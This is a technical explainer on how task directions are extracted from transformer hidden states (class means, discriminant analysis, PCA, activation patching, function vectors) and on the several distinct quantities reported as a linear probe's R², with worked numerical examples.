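# Finding task directions in transformer activations and interpreting a probe's R²

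## What is a task direction, and what does a linear probe measure?

A language model can pick up a rule from a few worked examples in its input. Given the text "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", a capable model will usually continue with "short", although nothing in the text mentions opposites. Researchers call this ability in-context learning and the rule the task. These models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as long lists of numbers. Some interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for the inferred task inside those lists. They often find that prompts with the same task shift the numbers in the same way, along what they call a task direction. Many papers report R², a standard measure of how well a linear formula fits data, to show how closely a model's internal numbers track the task.

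### From prompt to hidden state

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word, arrow and comma in the example is one token, the prompt has ten. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries. The ten vectors then pass through 32 layers, and every layer adds another vector to each one.

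Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At each position, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself; each layer reads from it and passes information to later layers only by adding to it. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position, so the ten-token prompt produces 320 hidden states in Llama-2-7B, one per token after each of the 32 layers.

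Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside each layer, works on one position at a time. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last position as a plain sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + MLP output + sum of the attention heads' outputs

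Researchers focus mostly on the last position, the third arrow, because the model predicts the next token from the hidden state there. A final linear step turns that hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Before the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the third arrow has the same vector as the other two. Any information that later distinguishes it, including the word "tall" and the fact that the examples pair opposites, has to arrive through attention.

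### Inferring a task

The single example "hot → cold" fits several rules. The second word might be the opposite of the first, or another word about temperature. Adding the example "big → small" rules out the temperature rule. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) treats the rule as an unobserved variable that the model must estimate from context. In one of its test cases, a dice game, a program picks a biased die from a fixed collection for each sequence, and the transformer receives only the rolls. If one die lands on six half the time and another one time in six, and both were equally likely at the start, then a single six makes the first die three times as likely as the second. More rolls make the estimate more precise. To predict the next roll well, a model needs some internal summary of this evidence, and researchers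 try to locate that summary.

A simple test by Todd and colleagues provides part of the reason to expect the summary to be a vector added to the hidden state. They took prompts with antonym examples, averaged the hidden states at the last token at layer 12 of GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), and added the average to the hidden state of prompts with no examples. GPT-J then gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The method did less well across six tasks at layer 9, where it raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%, while a vector built from selected attention heads reached 57.5%.

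Todd and colleagues conclude that the added vector triggers a computation that later layers carry out. Simple arithmetic on words cannot explain its effect, because an offset that leads from "hot" to "cold" would also have to lead from "cold" to "hot", and only the zero vector does both. The forum post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes one candidate for carrying out this computation, attention heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". Some evidence also suggests that models represent the rule separately from the word it applies to. When Anthropic researchers asked their model Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time.

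Yan and colleagues turn the idea into an equation that one can check:

hidden state ≈ mean over all tasks + task vector + vector for the current token

The task vector is the mean hidden state for one task minus the mean over all tasks. In the equation, the task contributes the same amount whatever the current token is. The equation applies after a long context, when the evidence has identified the task. Yan and colleagues found that earlier in the context, the hidden state mixes several task vectors in roughly the proportions given by the dice calculation. They also built a case where this description fails, using sequences with a string of brackets hidden among random tokens.

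The transformer's design gives a second, limited reason to expect linear structure. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that attention heads and the final scoring step read the residual stream through linear maps. They prove that any property recoverable through such a map lies in a subspace that is the same in every context. The proof assumes that a linear map can recover the property, so it leaves open which properties can be recovered this way. They also report an example where a linear probe does poorly. They trained a small transformer with a non-linear output stage on modular division, and in some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

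*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a different objection. Adding a vector at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly, so the sum of contributions does not predict the downstream effect. The note recommends judging linear methods by their results rather than by appeal to the architecture. That seems right, and it means the evidence has to come from experiments like the one with GPT-J.

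### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose each prompt's hidden state has only two coordinates. Antonym prompts cluster around (4, 3) and French-translation prompts around (0, 0), so the mean over the two tasks is (2, 1.5). Subtracting this mean from each cluster's center gives a task vector of (2, 1.5) for antonyms and (−2, −1.5) for translation. Both vectors have length 2.5 and point in opposite directions along one line, which is the task direction. Researchers usually describe a direction by a vector of length one, in this case (0.8, 0.6).

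To compute the dot product of two vectors, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. A new antonym prompt at (5, 3) is at (3, 1.5) relative to the mean, and the dot product of (3, 1.5) with the task direction (0.8, 0.6) is 2.4 + 0.9 = 3.3. The prompt's projection, which is the nearest point on the line, is therefore 3.3 units from the mean along the task direction. The remaining 0.6 units are at right angles to the line and reflect whatever else distinguishes this prompt.

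A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding some given vectors. One vector yields a line, and two vectors that point along different lines yield a plane. Task vectors are deviations from a common mean, so they sum to zero. Two tasks therefore give a line, and three give at most a plane. Forty tasks would take up at most 39 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance along a single direction is the variance of the activations' projections onto it, and the variances along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the total. A direction can account for a tiny share of the total variance and still separate the tasks perfectly if little else varies along it.

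### Linear probes and R²

A linear probe is a weighted sum that turns a hidden state into a prediction:

prediction = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its entries, and b is a constant. To fit a probe, a researcher collects hidden states from one layer and position, notes the true value of some property for each, and chooses w and b to make the squared errors as small as possible. This is ordinary least squares; many researchers add a ridge penalty, a cost on large weights. The model itself stays untouched. For properties that are categories, such as antonyms versus translation, the probe is a linear classifier and researchers usually report its accuracy. For numerical properties they report R²:

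R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the mean)

In the task family "add k", the prompt "3 → 5, 10 → 12, 7 →" has k = 2. In one example, there are five prompts with k from 1 to 5, and the probe can use only a single coordinate x of the hidden state. Least squares gives the prediction 0.6 + 0.8x for k.

| True k | Coordinate x | Prediction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing 3 |
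|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.44 | 4 |
| Sum | | | 3.60 | 10 |

R² is 1 − 3.6/10 = 0.64, so the probe removes 64% of the squared error that the constant guess leaves. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that do only as well as the mean. A least-squares fit with a constant term never scores below 0 on the data used to fit it, but it can on new prompts, where its weights may predict worse than the mean.

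Now drop the first and last prompts and keep the same probe. The squared errors of the remaining three sum to 2.00, guessing the mean also costs 2, and R² falls from 0.64 to 0. The probe and the three hidden states are exactly what they were; only the spread of tasks has shrunk. An R² therefore describes a probe together with a set of prompts, and quoting it as a property of the model alone makes little sense. (Papers also use the name R² for several other quantities, some of which run the prediction in the opposite direction.)

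### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea behind task directions and linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known wording, it says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, the space of hidden states. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hidden state as a sum of one vector per concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They argue that much of this work treats the hypothesis as a background assumption that no result could overturn.

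The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. This is testable and appears to be false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak form is that some features are directions. No counterexample can refute it, because it allows for other features that are not directions.

Lee and colleagues propose that a claim that a model represents a feature linearly should name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the set of inputs. They illustrate why the choice of feature matters with a transformer that researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. Given these four choices, the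 feature counts as linearly represented if some linear probe keeps its average error within a stated tolerance. With squared error, choosing the tolerance also sets a minimum R².

Meeting that standard establishes only that the property can be read out. Three separate claims tend to travel together under the one name, and the antonym prompt shows how they differ:

- A linear probe can read off from the hidden state that the task is antonyms.
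- Adding a vector to the hidden state can make the model produce antonyms.
- On an ordinary run, the model uses what lies along that direction to arrive at "short".

A good probe score supports the first claim, and the GPT-J experiment supports the second. The third is harder to establish, because an added vector may be larger than anything that occurs naturally, or may act through a route that the model does not normally use. Lee and colleagues mainly distinguish between whether a model forms a representation, which probes can test, and whether it uses that representation to produce the output, which requires an intervention to test. An intervention is a deliberate change to the hidden state during a run.

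Reading and changing also involve different mathematical objects, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) stress in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A task vector is a displacement in activation space, while a probe's w is a set of weights for measuring positions in that space. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, which makes them easy to confuse. In the graph-paper example, suppose the probe's weights are (0.8, 0.6), parallel to the task vector (2, 1.5). If we then record the first coordinate in units one tenth the size, the task vector becomes (20, 1.5), and the probe needs the weights (0.08, 0.6) to keep its predictions the same. The two arrows are now about 78 degrees apart, although only the units have changed.

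### Origins

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In a trained ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. They also found that the random, untrained layers of a small digit classifier cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, an early sign that a probe can do well on layers that have learned nothing.

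Research on tasks grew quickly in 2023. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the hidden state at the final arrow of a prompt with examples and substituted it for the corresponding hidden state in a prompt without examples. Across 18 tasks, the models kept around 80–90% of their usual accuracy, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor the substitution. Hendel and colleagues called the whole hidden state, with no mean subtracted, a "task vector". They borrowed the term from earlier research, where it referred to differences between model weights. In the same year, Todd and colleagues published their function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples.

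### From a score to a conclusion

Alain and Bengio intended their probes to test whether a given part of a model contains information about some factor. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed the model also used that information. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show that a probe can predict a factor well along a direction that has little effect on the model's output. They fitted a least-squares probe for people's birth years on 8,000 prompts in Llama-2-7B, and it reached an R² of about 0.93 on those same prompts. They then replaced the component along the probe's direction in one person's hidden state with the component from another person's. If the model relied on that direction, its prediction of the first person's decade of birth should have moved toward the second person's. It barely moved, and the error was the same as with no swap. A probe with a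 strong ridge penalty had a lower R², about 0.75, but swapping along its direction cut the error roughly in half.

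## How is a task direction extracted from activations?

The two birth-year probes predicted the same property in the same model, but their directions had very different effects on its output. Different methods for extracting a task direction can also produce directions with different effects. Each method starts by collecting hidden states from many prompts at a chosen layer and token position. Some methods then take averages, some fit a classifier or a regression, and some search for the attention heads that carry task information.

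### Averaging hidden states

The simplest estimator needs nothing but averages. With K tasks, let mₖ be the mean hidden state over the prompts for task k. The task vector is then

θₖ = mₖ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K) / K

The term after the minus sign is the grand mean. Averaging within a task cancels what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the query word. Subtracting the grand mean removes what all the prompts share, such as the arrow at the end. In their small transformers, Yan and colleagues estimated these vectors from 1,024 sequences per task. They pooled hidden states from a window of roughly 15 to 30 positions late in the sequence, because earlier hidden states still mix several tasks.

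The cancellation works only when nothing else differs systematically between the tasks. If the antonym prompts query adjectives and the translation prompts query nouns, the two means will also differ by part of speech. One remedy is to run the same queries with and without examples:

v = average over queries of (hidden state with examples − hidden state without examples)

*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) uses this formula at the final token, with either labeled examples or an instruction supplying the task. The subtraction removes whatever the query contributes equally to both prompts, but the difference still includes the effects of anything that comes with having examples of any task, such as a longer prompt.

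*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with mean differences for six properties. In every model, one direction accounted for at least 68% of the variation among the six difference vectors, which the paper attributes to a signal, shared by all six, that the prompt had changed. With several tasks, an easy fix is to subtract the average of their difference vectors from each one. If every task uses the same queries, the means without examples cancel, and the result is exactly the class-mean formula above.

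### Discriminant analysis and principal components

A difference of means ignores how the hidden states scatter around those means. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes the scatter into account. For two tasks, its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where Σ is the within-task covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies within a task and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ lowers the weight on directions in which prompts for the same task already differ a lot. If each task's hidden states form a bell-shaped cloud with the same Σ, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than LDA with a suitable threshold.

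For hidden states with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix Σ has more than eight million distinct numbers, usually far too many to estimate well. Shrinkage LDA pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this method to get a single probe direction for task families that share a binary label. Diagonal LDA ignores correlations between coordinates and only rescales each coordinate by its spread.

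Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the hidden states vary most, without using task labels. If the task is the main thing that varies, the leading components span the task subspace, and a clustering algorithm such as k-means can then find one center per task. But the current token also moves the hidden state, sometimes as much as the task does. Pooled PCA, which runs on all the hidden states together, can therefore return directions that mix task and token effects. Token-conditioned PCA first removes the effect of the current token, for instance by subtracting the mean hidden state for that token.

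Another variant of PCA works on pairs of prompts. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) takes the difference in activations between a prompt with a concept and one without it, multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, and keeps the top component. The random signs are needed because PCA normally subtracts the mean of its data, which would otherwise remove the average difference that the researcher wants to find.

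### Patching a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues faced a difficulty that averaging can hide. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the last arrow can draw on "Corn" as well as on the examples, so its hidden state may already contain part of the answer. They separated the rule from the query as follows:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and store the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L.
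2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone.
3. At layer L, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with the stored one, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model now answers "Yellow", the rule must have come through the stored hidden state, because the new prompt contains no examples and the stored state was computed without "Corn". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly.

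To check how much the choice of examples and dummy query matters, they extracted 50 such hidden states per task from LLaMA 7B. Hidden states for the same task lay closer together than those for different tasks, which gives some support for averaging them. They also tested patches that conflicted with the prompt. In one test, the prompt's examples paired each letter with the next letter of the alphabet, while the patched hidden state came from prompts about capitalizing letters. The model capitalized the letter 77% of the time. Without the patch, it gave the next letter 92% of the time.

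The stored hidden state still includes everything it has in common with hidden states from other tasks' prompts. Overwriting needs this shared content because the later layers need a complete hidden state. To get a task direction, one still has to average the hidden states over prompts and subtract the grand mean.

### Summing the outputs of selected heads

Todd and colleagues asked which attention heads bring the task to the last position. For each head, they first averaged its output at the final token over many prompts for one task. They then ran the model on prompts with the example outputs shuffled, such as "hot → small, big → cold", so that the examples no longer showed the rule. During that run they replaced the output of a single head with its stored average and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer:

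effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, with no replacement)

They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest scores. The same heads are used for every task. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task's prompts. In GPT-J, they kept 10 of 448 heads, most of them in the early-middle layers. These heads attended mainly to the examples' outputs.

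Todd and colleagues add a function vector to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. On prompts with shuffled examples, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%, while adding the average hidden state raised it to 79.5%. The gap was much wider on prompts with no examples, where the average hidden state barely helped. Shuffled examples probably narrow the gap because they still show the format and the kind of word to expect. These percentages cover only queries that the model gets right when given ten unshuffled examples.

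Later researchers have changed nearly every part of the method. A head's average output includes a part unrelated to the task, so *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) subtracts each head's average over a general corpus and injects only the deviation. The same centering step turns class means into task vectors. The number of heads also varies. Todd and colleagues list 20 for Llama-2-7B, while *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) uses 100 for the same model, so function vectors with the same name can differ between papers.

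The direction also depends on how the heads are chosen. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares heads chosen by causal effect with heads whose outputs are similar for the same concept, even when the question format differs. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the causal heads clustered by format, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 within a format, while vectors from the other heads clustered by concept. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had found a similar result with sums of only three heads. It seems that the vector that best makes a model perform a task is not always the best one for identifying the task.

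A task may have more than one function vector. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts function vectors from short written instructions as well as from examples. Both kinds of vector improve accuracy on prompts with no examples, but the sets of attention heads they come from only partly overlap.

### Reading a task out and encoding it

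A regression can predict a property, such as the task, from hidden states, or predict hidden states from the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls the first a decoding probe and the second an encoding probe. Neuroscientists have long used both. The two probes usually give different vectors.

Take the encoding regression first. Each prompt gets a one-hot label, a list of K numbers with a 1 for its own task and 0 everywhere else. The regression then predicts the hidden state of every prompt for task k with the same coefficient vector bₖ, and least squares chooses these vectors to minimize

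sum over prompts of ‖h − bₖ‖²

where k is the task of the prompt in question. Each prompt involves only its own task's vector, so the problem splits into K separate ones. The point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so bₖ = mₖ exactly. Subtract the grand mean and the result is the task vector. (If the regression has a constant term and leaves out one task's label, the coefficients are differences from that task's mean, which carry the same information.)

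The decoding regression predicts the label y from the hidden state h. Its weights are

w = C⁻¹ Cov(h, y)

where C is the covariance matrix of all the hidden states and Cov(h, y) lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. With two tasks, Cov(h, y) points along m₁ − m₂. The regression thus starts from the difference of means, and then C⁻¹ usually rotates it. The result has the same direction as the LDA formula above. A large ridge penalty pulls w back toward the difference of means.

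Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the consequences for brain recordings, and their simplest example applies to transformers unchanged. Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates,

a₁ = z + n
a₂ = n

where z is the quantity of interest and n is an unrelated disturbance. In a brain recording, n might be the heartbeat; in a transformer, it might be anything else about the prompt. Let z and n be independent, with variances 1 and 4. On its own, a₁ predicts z with an R² of only 0.2, because the disturbance swamps it. On its own, a₂ predicts nothing. But a₁ − a₂ equals z exactly, so the best readout has weights (1, −1) and an R² of 1.

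Half of that readout's weight is on a₂, which does not depend on z and is useful only for cancelling the noise in a₁. When z rises by 1, the hidden state moves by (1, 0). This is the encoding direction, and it is 45 degrees away from the readout.

The difference matters when someone tries to change z. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises z by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding the readout weights (1, −1) instead has the same effect as raising z by 2 and lowering n by 1, so it also changes the disturbance. Correlated noise alone makes the task vector differ from the probe weights here, without the change of units used in the earlier example.

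Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from the readout back to the encoding direction, which they call the activation pattern. For a single readout, one multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix:

pattern ∝ C w

In the example, C has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives the expected pattern, (1, 0). For an ordinary least-squares probe, the pattern is Cov(h, y), so with two tasks it gives the difference-of-means direction again. Weights and pattern coincide if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which Haufe and colleagues consider very unlikely for real brain data.

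In hidden states, too, probe weights seem to point in a different direction from the activation pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes that separate "recovering" from "failed" hidden states across 25 tasks. The median cosine between the activation pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the probe weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The labels are not task identities, but the algebra is the same for any label.

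Probes that cancel a shared, noisy component can also have perpendicular weights when the properties they predict push the hidden state in overlapping directions, so perpendicular weights alone do not show that the model encodes the properties separately. In the study of six metacognitive properties, the mean differences overlapped but the probe weights were almost perpendicular (the largest cosine was 0.15 in Qwen3-235B). The study takes the weights to reveal structure that averaging misses, which may be right, but cancelling a shared component could also explain them.

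### Comparing the estimators on one model

Yan and colleagues compared several estimators on a six-layer transformer they had trained on sequences from three Markov chains, each with a different table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. They took hidden states from one middle layer and fitted each with their earlier equation (grand mean, plus task vector, plus vector for the current token), but replaced the single task vector with a mix of all three, using nonnegative weights that add up to one. They measured fit as the share of the hidden states' variance that the whole formula explains. They also checked how well the weights predict the correct probabilities of the three tasks on held-out data, and whether setting the weights by hand steers the model to the matching output. The steering error, measured as a KL divergence (0 when two probability distributions are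 identical), was about 0.23 before steering.

| Estimator | Needs task labels | Fit (R²) | R² for task probabilities | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | yes | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.062 |
| Diagonal LDA | yes | 0.90 | 0.98 | not reported |
| Token-conditioned PCA | no | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.063 |
| Pooled PCA | no | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.093 |
| Random vectors of the same length | no | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.223 |

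Yan and colleagues don't explain why random vectors reach a fit of 0.58, but their set-up suggests a reason. Every row of the table uses the same grand mean and token vectors, and only the task vectors change. At this layer the current token contributes about as much variance as the task does, so the token vectors alone can explain roughly half of the variance. If so, the class means' fit of 0.90 should be compared with a baseline of about 0.58, not 0. The class means then explain about three quarters of the variance that the random vectors leave unexplained (0.32 out of 0.42), and pooled PCA explains a little over half. The other two measures avoid this problem, and the random vectors are nearly useless on both.

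Pooled PCA does worse because its leading components mix token and task directions. It did even worse in a second model, which was also trained on 64 rarer tasks. In that model, the largest weight from pooled PCA matched the most probable task at only 51% of positions, compared with 99% for token-conditioned PCA and 100% for class means.

The agreement among the top three methods is good evidence for class means, and token-conditioned PCA is the most convincing of them because it uses no labels. The agreement is weaker evidence about probes. Diagonal LDA was always likely to give vectors close to the class means (the cosines were at least 0.94) because it ignores correlations between coordinates, which are what separate (1, −1) from (1, 0) in the example from Haufe and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also say that a linear probe recovers the same vectors, but their probe regresses hidden states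 on labels, which gives the class means by construction. The comparison did not include an ordinary decoding probe, and the cosines of 0.30 and 0.23 suggest that its vectors could have been quite different.

The same estimator can produce different directions when the prompts change. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds vectors that affect how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. Two difference-of-means vectors, "contrastive" and "synthetic", had a cosine similarity of 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. Vectors found by optimization were almost perpendicular to both in all three models, yet had comparable effects on behavior. Similar effects are therefore poor evidence of a shared direction. This caution also applies to methods that learn a direction from the results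 of interventions, such as distributed alignment search.

### Choosing the layer, the position and the number of examples

The choice of layer matters at least as much as the choice of formula. In the Markov-chain model, Yan and colleagues accounted for the variance explained by the current token and the model's output scores, then measured how much of the remaining variance the task label could explain. The label explained 3–5% in the first two layers, about 70% in the middle two and about 42% in the last. Early layers have not yet gathered the evidence about the task, and by the last layers the hidden state mostly encodes the next token. Hendel and colleagues tested larger models and found that patching also worked best at an intermediate layer, regardless of model size.

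Researchers usually find the best layer by trying them all. According to *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), standard implementations of patching and function vectors choose the layer or the heads on a validation set of 32 labeled examples. An accuracy measured on 32 examples has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so the ranking of neighboring layers could easily change by chance. Yan and colleagues choose their middle layers by the R² of the task subspace on held-out data. A layer chosen this way will tend to look a little better than it is, unless the final score is computed on data that wasn't used to choose it.

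Researchers usually take activations at the separator after the query, because the model needs the task information there to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, Yan and colleagues used the colon after the query word, with 20 examples per prompt and 100 prompts per task. They kept only tasks that the model performed accurately, because a mean over prompts where the model has not inferred the rule contains little information about it.

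It is less clear how far these patterns hold in other models. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on problems such as linear regression, where the task is a hidden list of weights and the examples are pairs of inputs and outputs. When they put a separator between input and output, like the arrow in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues, they found no sign of the task at the separator. When each output directly followed its input, they found the task at the output tokens. Copying the hidden state from there into a prompt without examples gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. They suspect that a pretrained language model uses the meaning of the arrow, while in a small model the arrow is only a placeholder.

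In this setting, patching a three-layer model worked best at the second layer, where PCA plots also showed clusters for each task beginning to form, though with considerable overlap. With four or more layers, no single layer stood out for linear regression. In an eight-layer model, patching did barely better than guessing, although the model could still learn the task from examples. Yang and colleagues think that deeper models spread the task information over several layers. When they added a training term that rewarded correct answers from a patched hidden state, patching came close to the model's normal performance, as long as the chosen layer was not an early one.

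In several of the linear-regression models, the task was clearest after about four examples and became harder to locate as more were added. This is in some tension with averaging over late positions, which worked well for Yan and colleagues, and it suggests checking more than one context length.

Averaging and patching both assume that one vector is enough to specify a task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a reason why it sometimes is not. They conjecture that a patched hidden state acts like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt. In the simplified transformers they analyze, a prompt with one example (x, y) leads to the prediction

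prediction for a new input q ∝ y (x · q)

The prediction is a multiple of the same y for every q. A rule whose outputs point in several independent directions cannot fit this form, so patching should fail on it even if the model performs the task well from a full set of examples. Dong and colleagues tested this with one-to-one mappings that no predictor of this form can solve, and patching failed on them in real language models too. They also found that injecting several vectors into prompts that already contained examples improved accuracy across a range of tasks.

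## Which R² is being reported?

When Yan and colleagues compared ways to extract task vectors, they reported R² values of 0.90 and 0.98 for the same class means in the same model. Both are correct, because the first is the share of variance explained in the hidden states and the second is the share explained in the task probabilities. Papers on task directions use R² for at least four quantities, which can differ by a factor of 100 on the same data.

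| Quantity | Share of what | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding R² | variance of the task variable | How well does a linear function of the hidden state predict the task? |
| Encoding R², or reverse R² | variance of the hidden states | How much of the variation in hidden states does a linear function of the task predict? |
| Projection R² | squared length of the centered hidden states | How much of the hidden state lies inside a given task subspace? |
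| Partial R² | variance that other variables leave unexplained | How much does the task add once the other variables are known? |

An artificial example shows how far apart these R² values can be. Suppose a hidden state has 100 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. There are two equally common tasks, and the task variable z is 1 for one and −1 for the other. The first coordinate always equals z, so the other 99 are independent of the task.

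### Decoding R²

Decoding R² is the R² of the "add k" example:

decoding R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

The sums run over prompts, ẑ is the probe's prediction, and z̄ is the mean of z. In the 100-coordinate example, a probe with weight 1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the rest predicts z exactly, so its decoding R² is 1.

The probe's R² would still be 1 if the hidden state had another thousand irrelevant coordinates, given enough data to fit the probe. It would also be 1 if the first coordinate were a thousand times smaller, because the probe could use a weight a thousand times larger. This R² therefore doesn't measure how large the task signal is compared with everything else in the hidden state.

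A ridge penalty changes this. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, probed DINOv3-B/16, a transformer that processes images. They made artificial scenes of four people and two animals, and predicted the figures' 12 position coordinates from the network's 768-entry summary vector. With a fixed ridge penalty, decoding R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The untrained network's features have less variance, so its probe needs larger weights and the same penalty lowers its R² more. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained network's R² rose to 0.66.

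Papers also combine the scores for several outputs in different ways. Some average the R² of each output, as Kutluozen and colleagues do for the 12 coordinates. Others compute a pooled R², adding up the squared errors and the squared deviations from each output's mean across all outputs before dividing. Suppose two outputs have variances 9 and 1, and a probe predicts the first perfectly and the second no better than its mean would. The average R² is 0.5, while the pooled R² is 0.9.

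### Encoding R² and its ceiling

Encoding R² is the score of the encoding regression, from the task to the hidden state:

encoding R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here ĥ = Wz + b is the least-squares prediction and h̄ is the mean hidden state. In the 100-coordinate example, the regression predicts the first coordinate perfectly and predicts 0 for each of the others. It explains 1 of the 100 units of variance, so encoding R² is 0.01, although decoding R² is 1.

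Kutluozen and colleagues give a formula that makes the reason explicit. If h = Az + μ + ε, where μ is a constant and the residual ε is uncorrelated with z, then

encoding R² = tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) / [tr(A Cov(z) Aᵀ) + tr Cov(ε)]

The trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The numerator is therefore the variance the task contributes, and the denominator also includes the variance from everything else that moves the hidden state. A lot of unrelated variation makes the ratio small, no matter how well a probe can read out z.

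Least squares guarantees that ε is uncorrelated with z, so this condition is not an assumption about the model. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a transformer on artificial 32-token sentences, each generated by a tree of hidden symbols, and regressed the model's activations on labels for all 63 nodes of the tree. Their residual is therefore uncorrelated with every node's label. It still contains anything that a sum of one vector per node cannot express, such as an effect that appears only when two nodes take particular values together. The variance that an encoding R² leaves unexplained is thus unexplained only by a regression of that form, and it may still depend on the task.

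How a researcher codes the task matters for the same reason. If the regression for "add k" receives k as a number, its predictions must lie along a straight line, but if each value of k has its own label, the predictions are the class means, wherever they lie. On the data used for the fit, separate labels never give a lower R², and they give a higher one whenever the means lie along a curve. When Kutluozen and colleagues compared trained and untrained image networks on standard test sets, in two of six cases the coding of the factors determined which network had the higher encoding R².

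For the trained DINOv3 network, the position coordinates had a decoding R² of 0.88 but an encoding R² of only 0.18. Averaging the vectors for all image patches, a different way to summarize the same images, gave a lower decoding R² (0.82) and a higher encoding R² (0.28). From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, decoding R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while encoding R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A larger model may well represent positions more precisely while also representing many other things.

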